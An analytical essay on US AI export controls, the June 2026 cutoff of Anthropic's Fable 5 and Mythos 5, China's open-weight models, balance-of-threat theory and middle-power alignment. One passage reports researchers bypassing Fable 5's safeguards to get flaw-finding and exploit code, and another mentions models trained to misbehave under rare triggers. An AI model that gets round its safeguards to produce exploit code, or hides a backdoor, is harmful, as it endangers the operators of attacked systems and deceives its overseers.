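Anthropic set up its own tiered access without any law requiring it. In early April 2026 it announced that about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic would not release it to the public. Members of this scheme, Project Glasswing, searched their own code for flaws and found more than 10,000 serious ones within about two months. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

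Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of these countries, citing the Financial Times. Twelve had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Framework, and the other two were India and Switzerland. Anthropic, a private company in close contact with the US government, had chosen mostly countries that the government had already favored.

Membership gave Glasswing members a head start in repairing their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards. Members that lost access would keep the repairs they had already made, much as a country keeps the chips it has received, but they would have to find flaws in new code some other way.

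### The June 2026 cutoff

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing members could use it.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either version, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed online.

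The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials may have had other worries. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions anonymous reports that the government feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through this gap in the safeguards.

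The government was also stretching its legal powers. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
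- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence where a product might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and another order on the same grounds would invite the same challenge.

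The government relented in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members.

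OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, but at first gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. Winter-Levy writes that the government "barred" a public release, whereas OpenAI described the limit as a government request. The difference may not have been large, since the government had issued its order to Anthropic only two weeks earlier.

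On 30 June the department withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Lutnick announced that exporting the models no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocked more harmless requests as well.

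The United States had asked nothing of any foreign government, so this was not coercion in the usual sense. But the cutoff showed that the government could cut off the rest of the world in an evening by sending a letter to one company. Its practical weakness was that Americans lost access too. A cutoff aimed at one country would be easier to arrange, since AI companies already turn away customers in places such as China by checking their location and payment details. If companies got better at checking identity, threats would become more believable, because the government could carry them out with less disruption to American users.

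### What China offers instead

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their best models. A foreign government can run these models on its own machines and adapt them, which makes a cutoff from American models less threatening. A country with enough chips could fall back on a model only three to seven months behind the public frontier, based on the lags that Raschka and Barry measured.

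Beijing can't switch off a model that users have already downloaded. It could stop companies from publishing the next one, leaving users with a model that fell further behind each month. Chinese developers also have some influence over their models' answers, for example about Taiwan, although a user with the weights can retrain them. A developer might even train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances that tests would miss. People who use a Chinese model through the developer's online service are in a weaker position, because the developer can close their accounts and their data goes to a company that has to obey Chinese law.

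Infrastructure would give China a firmer hold over other states. Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services abroad, and a data centre built on Huawei chips depends on Huawei for software, repairs and replacements. In 2025 Leicht predicted that China might repeat its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of building roads, ports and power stations abroad. Countries that had failed to secure chips in time would accept quick help from China and become locked into Chinese technology.

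So far China has had trouble making that offer on a large scale, because it is short of advanced chips at home. American pressure has also made it harder. In May 2025, about a week after the American warning about Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use 3,000 of them. Her office soon withdrew the remarks.

A country that owns American chips can also run a Chinese model on them if an American developer closes its account, and neither government can easily stop it. That may be why the bureau's 2025 warning covered Chinese models running on American chips. But a country that rents computing power from an American cloud company could lose the chips and the model together.

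### When does the lever work?

Winter-Levy expects the United States to have the incentive and ability to restrict its best models if progress is fast and the frontier premium is large. Restricting them would require American companies to stop rivals from copying their methods or training on their models' outputs. At the end of 2026 the premium is only a few months for most purposes, so losing access to a model is a limited threat, except perhaps in cybersecurity. Losing access to future chips is a more serious threat, because a country needs chips whichever model it chooses.

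A threat also works only if the customer can avoid punishment by complying. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between states, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that an opponent who expects punishment either way has no reason to comply with a military threat. The government's June order did not meet this condition. It barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models ten days after the company had welcomed organisations from more than 15 countries into Glasswing, and those organisations could have done nothing to prevent it.

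Customers who fear an arbitrary cutoff have reason to prepare for one. In the invented example, switching models in a hurry cost $3 billion. Suppose the country could avoid that expense by keeping a second model ready for $200 million a year. This is worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff in any year is above about 7% (0.2 ÷ 3). A government that had put the chance at 2% would not pay for the backup, but it would if the events of June raised its estimate to 10%. With the backup ready, a six-month cutoff would cost it $6 billion instead of $9 billion, so it would refuse the $7 billion demand it would once have accepted. Using this leverage against one customer can therefore weaken it against all the others. Some European lawmakers were already calling it a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

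Britain gave an early example of a supplier going back on a deal at the start of August 1914, when it seized two battleships that British yards were finishing for the Ottoman Empire. Ottoman citizens had donated money towards the ships. Germany promptly handed over two of its own warships, and the empire entered the war on Germany's side that autumn. The seizure can't fully explain that choice, because Ottoman leaders signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August after days of negotiation. But the seizure angered the Ottoman public and let Germany pose as the more generous friend.

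Export controls have also driven customers away in peacetime. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who compared the June order to America's failed attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. But encryption was much easier to replace, since a few good programmers anywhere could write it. Satellites are a closer parallel. In 1999 the United States began controlling exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, and European manufacturers responded by designing some without American parts. At the end of 2012, Congress passed a law that allowed looser rules.

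The Europeans already had a satellite industry and still needed years. A country without chip factories would need far longer to replace American chips, so the United States could probably use its control over chips as leverage more than once before its customers stopped depending on them. Those customers can protect themselves against losing access to a model much sooner, by owning some of their chips and keeping an open-weight model ready to run.

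## Which AI leader do other states see as a threat?

On power alone, other governments should be most wary of the United States, the stronger of the two AI leaders. Yet in the years up to 2023 many of them acted against Chinese technology companies instead, often at American urging. Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory could explain this, because in it states respond to threats, and power is only one part of a threat. Schweller lists the four parts:

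- *Aggregate power* is a state's total resources.
- *Nearness* matters because states can attack a neighbour more easily than a distant country.
- *Offensive capability* is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost.
- *Perceived intentions* are how aggressive other governments believe the state to be, rightly or wrongly.

Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, gave no formula for combining the factors that make a state threatening, and thought nobody could tell in advance which would matter most in a given case. He also wrote that joining the strongest state is risky because it "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". That risk looks smaller if the strongest state has behaved well for a long time.

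### Walt's evidence from the Middle East

Walt tested the theory on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He compared five hypotheses: states balance against threats, bandwagon with them, choose partners with a similar ideology, align with states that give them aid, or align with a foreign power that influences their politics from within, through means such as agents and propaganda. Balancing explained far more than the others.

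Threat can matter more than old enmities when states choose allies. In 1955 Saudi Arabia allied with Egypt against Iraq, whose royal family was a long-standing rival of the Saudis. Two years later it moved towards the kings of Iraq and Jordan, because President Nasser of Egypt was appealing directly to Arabs rather than to their rulers and had become the greater danger. Shared ideology was a weak bond, and *The Origins of Alliances* concludes that some ideologies divide the states that share them. Syria and Iraq, both ruled by branches of the Baath party, were bitter enemies for much of the 1970s.

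Some scholars think Walt underrated ideology, since Arab governments sided against Israel for decades. But Israel was also a nearby, well-armed enemy, so this case doesn't show whether they did so because of ideology or because of the military threat.

The theory also explains why Cold War alliances were lopsided. In a review of Walt's book, Stuenkel (2013) notes that the American alliance system had three times as many people as the Soviet one. The United States was the stronger superpower, but the Soviet Union was near most of the countries that had to choose and had a large army built to take territory.

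### Power, distance and the means of attack

A lead in AI is only part of aggregate power. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) describes China as America's economic and military peer, with about 15% of the world's goods exports compared with 8% for the United States. A government that worries about factories and ships as well as AI models may not think America is far ahead.

AI has probably made distant states more threatening than they were, but nearby states remain more threatening than distant ones. A hacker can attack a power station from another continent. In 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into networks that run American power, water and transport, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The agencies were mainly concerned about a war over Taiwan, which is about 130 km from the Chinese coast. Cyberattacks are also more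 dangerous when an army is close enough to exploit them. Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used about an hour before the invasion of February 2022. The same attack cut off thousands of modems elsewhere in Europe, where it was a nuisance.

Software that picks targets or steers a swarm of attack drones is clearly offensive, but other AI capabilities are harder to classify. Claude Mythos could help either an attacker or a defender, so the threat it poses to a country depends partly on whether that country can use it too. Project Glasswing made the model less threatening to the project's members but did nothing to reassure everyone else.

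Governments also have to decide whether to count a company's AI models as part of its country's military power. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and the army to share technology, so foreign officials tend to treat all advanced Chinese AI as potentially military. Chinese officers view American companies similarly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. The Pentagon has since given military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes that view easier to defend.

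Walt's definition of offensive capability is a poor fit for a state's power to cut off foreign access to its AI models. A state that does this, as the United States did in June 2026, can greatly harm other countries without threatening their borders.

### How governments read intentions

The AI policies of China and the United States give other governments some clues about their intentions. China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for unchallenged American dominance in technology. An official in Delhi could see either plan as a threat or as a boast to please voters and investors. How the two states treat other countries is probably more informative.

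For decades that record favoured the United States. Walt (2026) argues in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that its allies stayed after the Soviet collapse out of habit, as insurance against an uncertain future, because the price of American protection was low, and because Washington directed its worst impulses at other countries. Walt thinks the last reason no longer holds. President Trump has talked of annexing Greenland and making Canada the 51st state, has used tariffs to punish allies for unrelated policies, and had the president of Venezuela seized. In December 2025 Danish military intelligence warned, in unusually direct public language for an ally, that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies".

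China's reputation has changed too. Its diplomats often used to insult foreign governments, but Walt observes that they now mostly present China as a responsible power. Chinese state media have used the contrast with the United States. In April 2026 the *People's Daily*, under the pen name Zhong Sheng (2026), borrowed Walt's phrase "predatory hegemony" to explain the American and Israeli attack on Iran. But China's neighbours judge it by other evidence, including its claims to Taiwan and most of the South China Sea. In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt (2025) argued that a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail, and that the United States could help its Asian partners balance against it.

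### What the public thinks

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 32,000 adults in 25 countries open-ended questions about which country was their own country's most important ally and which was its greatest threat. Pew's *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (2025) reports that the United States was the most common answer for ally in 12 of the 24 countries surveyed outside the United States, and for threat in six, with some ties in both cases.

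Distance still seems to matter a lot. People in the Asia-Pacific tended to name China as the main threat, while Europeans tended to name Russia. At least three-quarters of adults in Poland and Sweden named Russia, according to Pew Research Center (2025). America's neighbours named the United States. In Canada 59% did so, nearly three times the 2019 share, as Play 103.7's *Most Canadians now see U.S. as top threat, Pew survey shows* reported, although 25% of Canadians still called the United States their most important ally.

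Nearness can't explain every answer. Pew Research Center found that the United States was the most common answer to both questions in Argentina, Brazil and Kenya, as well as in Canada and Mexico. One possible reason is that a country that depends heavily on a partner has a lot to lose if that partner turns on it.

Allies also disagree about China. In surveys from September 2025, Americans saw both China and Russia as major military threats, but Germans saw only Russia that way, according to Pew Research Center's *German Views of the U.S.-Germany Relationship Turn Sharply Negative* (2025). A German government that limits Chinese AI therefore can't count on public fear of China to justify the restrictions.

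Opinion moved sharply against the United States in 2026. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) draws on interviews held from 8 February to 13 May in about three dozen countries. WRVO (2026) reported that China was more popular than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, and less popular in six. A year earlier, in a smaller set of 24 countries, the United States had led in eight and China in seven. Griffiths's *China now viewed more favourably than U.S. in 20 countries* (2026) reports that across 20 countries in the 2026 survey, 46% of people viewed China favourably and 36% viewed the United States favourably.

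These later figures measure liking rather than fear, and the war with Iran began during the interviews. A Filipino might dislike American policy and still be more afraid of the Chinese coastguard. The 2026 Democracy Perception Index covered threats, and people in most of the nearly 100 countries surveyed named the United States as the biggest threat to the world, according to Geopolitical Economy Report's *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China*. That outlet is strongly hostile to American foreign policy, and people may see a country as a threat to the world without seeing it as a threat to their own country.

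None of these questions was about AI, so the answers show which country people fear in general, not whose models they would rather avoid. Still, ministers can't ignore these fears. Walt attributes much of Mark Carney's victory in Canada's 2025 election to his campaign against Trump.

### A study of balancing against China

Maria Papageorgiou, Muhammed Can and Alena Vieira applied Walt's theory to emerging technologies in a 2024 study, summarised in the University of Exeter's *International balance of power determined by Chinese control over emerging technologies*. They gathered figures and policy decisions from 2017 to 2023 on AI, quantum computing, chips, 5G mobile networks and related fields. They measured power by indicators such as market share and research output, including China's 40% share of the world's AI publications from 2010 to 2021. They judged offensive capability mainly by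 military-civil fusion, and intentions by espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. They considered geography, another factor in Walt's theory, obsolete.

They then sorted Western responses by intensity. Diplomatic coordination, such as joint declarations on 5G security, was the mildest. Bans and export controls came next. Britain, for example, ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by 2027, and the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. Partnerships that left China out, such as the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, were the most intense. The three researchers concluded that Western states were gradually balancing against China, and that threat explained this better than power, since the United States was still stronger than China.

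The evidence shows that these governments acted together, but it is weaker about their reasons. Most were already American allies, as the researchers acknowledge, and the United States had pressed many of them hard to exclude Huawei. The study counts accepting American recommendations as balancing against China, but this could equally be called bandwagoning with the United States. Telling the two apart would require comparing countries that felt threatened by China but faced no American pressure with countries that faced American pressure but felt no Chinese threat. The researchers also never scored the United States on the same four factors. They described their work as a plausibility probe, which checks whether an idea is worth testing properly, so their claim to have validated the theory goes too far.

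The perceived threat from the United States has grown since their data ended. In 2023 a European government could side with the United States against Chinese technology without worrying much about American intentions. Canada barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2022, but in January 2026 Carney flew to Beijing and announced a "new strategic partnership" with China. So if the theory is right, AI alignments formed before 2025 are a poor guide to later ones.

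### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics can fairly object that "threat" is broad enough to fit any outcome. In Schweller's summary of the early debate, for example, the political scientist Steven David argued that weak rulers often side with a hostile power in order to fight more dangerous enemies at home. Schweller thought this was consistent with Walt's theory, because such rulers are still balancing against their worst threat. But if joining a power can also count as balancing against a worse threat, no alignment can count as evidence against the theory.

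Walt's January 2026 essay runs a similar risk. He says allied leaders flattered Trump in 2025 because breaking with the United States would hurt them and a coalition was difficult to organise. When they began to keep their distance, he says the theory predicted it. Both explanations may well be true, but between them they could fit whatever the allies did.

Walt deserves some credit for making the argument in advance. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, written around 2000, he argued that other states were not balancing against American power partly because the United States used it with restraint, and that they might start if that restraint ended.

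The theory would be easier to test if researchers used surveys and published intelligence assessments to measure perceived threat before they looked at alignments. For instance, they could rank countries by how much their fear of the United States grew between 2019 and 2025, then see how much each reduced its dependence on American chips and models by 2028. The theory predicts that Canada and Denmark will reduce theirs more than Poland, allowing for what each can afford. If they don't, the theory has failed, and researchers should not revise their estimates of perceived threat afterwards to save it.

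### Could the United States make itself less threatening?

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its adversaries through *restraint*, by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They call such use "trampling". The proposal is meant to serve American interests, because a rival that expects to be trampled might attack first. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a war.

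The difficulty is that an aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest therefore look for signals that cost something, and distinguish four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow rules |
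| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that work |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets left with a third party |

The timing of a signal's cost affects whether the signal reassures other states. Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by taking advantage of a rival, and *m* the cost of the signal. If the government bears *m* only when it breaks its promise, it gets V − *m* by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it will keep its word only if *m* is at least as large as V. If it bears *m* in either case, it gets V − *m* by breaking the promise and −*m* by keeping it. It then does better by breaking the promise however large *m* is, so sunk and instalment costs reassure nobody on their own.

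Even a penalty for breaking the promise may not be enough, for two reasons. Patell and Guest call the first the *power shift problem*. Powerful AI could make V enormous and *m* trivial, since a state that dominates the world has little need of a good reputation, and a sum that looks huge today may be small in a much richer economy. The second is the *type shift problem*. The people in charge may want different things once they have overwhelming power, or they may be replaced, and a sincere promise from today's president is weak evidence of what a later one will do.

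The steps that the United States could take soon are modest. It could hold regular talks with rivals, appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and have developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike. Such a requirement would need careful wording to cover an AI-enabled strike, which might take an hour and involve no soldiers. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons are on the way.

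Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would bind the United States more tightly:

- In an *escrow*, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it trampled anyone, the host could seize or destroy them.
- *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or that switch themselves off when they enter a rival's airspace.
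- *Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike.

Each has obvious weaknesses. A country with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force. It would also have to keep replacing them as they aged. Both sides would have an incentive to fool the sensors. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no ordinary weapons or unrestricted AI in reserve, which again raises the earlier problems of inspection and of guarantees built into hardware.

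Reassurance doesn't have to be complete, though, because a rival would be unsure about several things. In an invented example, a rival puts the chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage at 50%, the chance that the United States would get it first at 60%, and the chance that it would then trample others at 80%. Multiplying these gives a 24% risk of being trampled. If being trampled would be five times as bad as fighting a preventive war now, the rival should attack when the risk is above 20%. Measures that lowered the last estimate to 60% would cut the risk to 18%, making waiting the better choice. This is the best argument for the modest options, but it works only if the rival starts fairly close to the threshold.

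America's allies have already seen something like a type shift. Many treated Trump's first term as an exception, but Walt thinks the second has ended their hope that it was. Most of their fears are less severe than being trampled, so smaller commitments might help. If chips were held in escrow in an allied country, its government could seize them if the United States cut off the country's access to American models, whereas the United States could withdraw a promise not to repeat the June order by sending another letter.

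## When do smaller states side with an AI leader?

Many foreigners grew warier of the United States in 2025 and 2026, yet about two dozen governments joined a US-led AI coalition. Scholars have several explanations for why a state might side with a stronger one.

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt expected bandwagoning mostly from weak states, which add little to a defensive coalition and suffer badly if it loses. He also expected it from states with no allies to turn to. Finland had lost territory to the Soviet Union in two wars, and no Western government was prepared to defend it, so it signed a treaty with Moscow in 1948. It kept its independence and its elections. A government also has to believe that it can appease the stronger state, because concessions to a state that can't be satisfied only strengthen it. In wartime, states tend to join the side that is about to win. Romania changed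 sides in August 1944, days after a Soviet offensive broke through its front.

Schweller also described a looser motive than the hope of gain. Some governments in poorer countries moved closer to the Soviet Union during the Cold War because communism looked like the wave of the future. Much of today's talk about AI is similar.

In AI, almost every country is weak and lacks strong allies, so neither condition can explain why one government joins the United States and another holds back. Governments differ more in what they could gain, who they expect to win, and whether they think cooperation will satisfy Washington. The June 2026 cutoff gave them reason to doubt that it will, since foreign organisations that had cooperated with Anthropic lost access along with everyone else.

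### Powell's model

Robert Powell, an American political scientist, used game theory in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) to work out when a state should balance, bandwagon or wait. The model has three states and runs roughly like this:

1. One state decides whether to attack one of the other two, both, or neither.
2. If it attacks only one, the third state can join the attacker, join the victim or stay out.
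3. Each side's chance of winning depends on its strength. Allies may be stronger together than the sum of their separate forces.
4. The losers drop out, and the survivors divide the gains according to how strong they are against each other.

A third state is more likely to win if it joins the stronger side, but afterwards it has to bargain with a partner that hardly needs it. If it joins the weaker side, it is less likely to win but would have more say over the result. If it stays out, it avoids the losses of fighting but may have to deal with the winner alone. Powell found no general tendency to balance against the stronger side, and staying out is attractive when allies gain little by combining forces.

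A smaller state does best by joining the stronger side when the better odds of winning outweigh its worse bargaining position there, and when the advantage over staying out exceeds the losses from fighting. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how close the choice can be. Suppose the leader has a strength of 5, its rival 3 and a small state 2, and that both the odds of winning and each ally's share of the gains are proportional to strength.

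| The small state | Chance of winning | Share of the gains if it wins | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the leader | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| Joins the rival | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The two effects cancel exactly. Since the small state already has 20% of the total strength, it should stay out of the fight if the winner would respect that share.

The small state should join the leader if strength affects the chance of winning more than assumed above. If its help raised the leader's chance to 85% while a fight alongside the rival stayed even, its expected share with the leader would be 24%. The leader could also offer a better deal. With a 70% chance of winning, a promise of 40% of the gains would raise the small state's expected share to 28%. But if the leader later cut the payment to 20%, the small state would average only 14% and would have done better with the rival.

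A government choosing an AI supplier faces much the same trade-off as a state choosing sides in a war. The leader is more likely to have the best models in five years, but the further ahead it gets, the less it needs any particular partner. A country that expects the American lead to grow should therefore settle terms early, while it still has something the United States wants. Unlike Powell's third state, it can often deal with both sides at once, unless one of them forbids it.

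### Four possible worlds

How much a country gains by siding with the leader depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy describes four worlds, which differ in the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap or free ones. The last column of the table gives the behaviour one would expect in each world, based on Powell's trade-off and Schweller's hope of gain.

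| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Likely behaviour of smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buy from both sides and commit to neither |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Hedge on models, but seek chips from whoever will supply them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Side with the leader for access, with time to bargain |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Side with the leader quickly, on poor terms unless it needs them |

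If free models are nearly as good as the leader's, a government has little reason to side with the leader, since it would give up freedom of action for an advantage of a few months. But when progress is fast, a country needs a great deal of computing power to keep up, and the best chips still come from American firms. A government might therefore run Chinese models and still seek good relations with Washington to get chips for its data centres.

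A large premium favours bandwagoning, though slow progress gives countries time to compare offers or build their own alternatives. In Chokepoint World, they lack both that time and good substitutes. Winter-Levy expects allies in this scenario to lobby for privileged access, especially for their government agencies, and advises some middle powers to find a place in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Such a position is useful in almost every scenario, so it is a safer investment than a national model that may be obsolete in a year.

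The two variables are linked. If progress comes mainly from using more chips, it will probably be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. Progress is now fast and the premium is still small for most purposes, so most countries are closer to Transform or Die. Cybersecurity, where developers control access to the best models more tightly, is closer to Chokepoint World.

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that whether smaller states take sides also depends on the leaders' own strategies. If both leading powers treat AI mainly as a weapon and restrict access to their best models, middle powers have to choose a patron and earn its trust by guarding model weights, securing data centres and enforcing export controls. If both treat AI more like oil, a country needs only enough income to buy it and can trade with both.

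The hardest case for a middle power is when the United States restricts its best AI systems while China offers slightly weaker ones cheaply and on easy terms. Much of this has already happened, although the American restrictions have been erratic. A government that accepts the Chinese systems may regret it if the restricted American ones later become essential for security or for competing in world markets.

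### Four strategies

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialise, align, share and hedge.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands is through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC. This improves its bargaining position with either power. It is also risky, because nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s, and foreign buyers may acquire the ones that do. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, for more than $500 million in 2014. Many in Britain welcomed the sale, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss.

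A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower's technology in return for access, lower costs and protection. Chatham House thinks this suits states with acute security threats, little technical capacity or an already close relationship with one of the two powers. The country loses access to the rival's technology and markets, and is vulnerable if its patron changes its mind. The recommended precautions are a written agreement on when the patron may suspend access, and enough local engineers to make leaving possible. Powell's trade-off supports the first precaution, since a partner's bargaining position is usually strongest before it commits.

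Sharing means pooling money and bargaining power with other middle powers to avoid choosing a patron. The European Union has gone furthest, but its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.

A country that hedges uses several suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most. This takes skilled officials, contracts that prevent lock-in and money for duplicate systems, and it may make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House names Japan and Singapore as suitable candidates. But the Japanese arrangements it describes combine Nvidia chips and American cloud services with Japanese firms and Japanese-language models, and include no Chinese supplier. They protect Japan against a careless ally but, unlike Malaysia's policy, don't hedge between rival powers. Japan was also one of the first countries to join the American coalition.

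### What Pax Silica members have agreed to

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the seven founders: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February, and four other countries before a summit in Washington in late June. Ten more signed around the time of the summit, bringing the membership to 24, and Italy became the 25th member in July. The European Commission also signed on behalf of the EU.

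The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They "encourage" joint projects, "seek" to build trusted networks and agree to take complementary actions "as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The text has no deadlines, spending targets or penalties, and it does not mention China. The reward is just as vague, since members will only "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

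An even looser group of 35 countries signed an "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

The June summit took place while the American order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models was still in force, but ten governments joined anyway. They may have cared more about chips and investment than about access to two models, or hoped that members would get better treatment next time. Signing may also have required so little of them that the order made no difference.

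The seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were also about to sign. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including manufacturing know-how, that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks, and planned five working groups on subjects ranging from innovation policy to technology security.

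The State Department called this "a working partnership with a common baseline", The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reported. The baseline is still limited. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the governments did not specify how they would carry out their commitments. The department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

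Membership has not reliably brought favours either. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department named it as one of five countries whose purchases of advanced AI chips would need new licences.

Signing either declaration is therefore weak evidence of bandwagoning. A government that planned to keep buying from both sides could sign as easily as one that had chosen the United States. Better evidence would be a step that requires some sacrifice, such as dropping a Chinese supplier, investing heavily in American projects or accepting American control over how a data centre operates.

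The Philippines has agreed to host an industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The government estimates that the site could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Opponents fear that it would strain water and power supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people, and Maxwell describes tens of thousands of people protesting against it. The Philippines is in a dispute with China over the South China Sea, so by hosting the hub it may be siding with the stronger AI power to balance against a more threatening neighbour.

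### The Gulf states and India

The UAE is the clearest case of bandwagoning for profit. G42, its leading AI company, sold its holdings in Chinese firms and promised to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and UAE governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those built in the UAE. OpenAI and its partners plan to use one gigawatt of the campus for Stargate UAE, the first foreign branch of their American data-centre project.

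Chatham House describes this as alignment from a position of strength, because Abu Dhabi used its money, energy and location to win large concessions. The case fits Schweller's account much better than Walt's, because the UAE had little reason to fear an American attack and much to gain from becoming a centre for AI.

The gains came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Press reports in May 2025 put the UAE's supply at up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips for G42 and the same amount for Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. The United States could take its time because G42 had given up its Chinese ties well before then.

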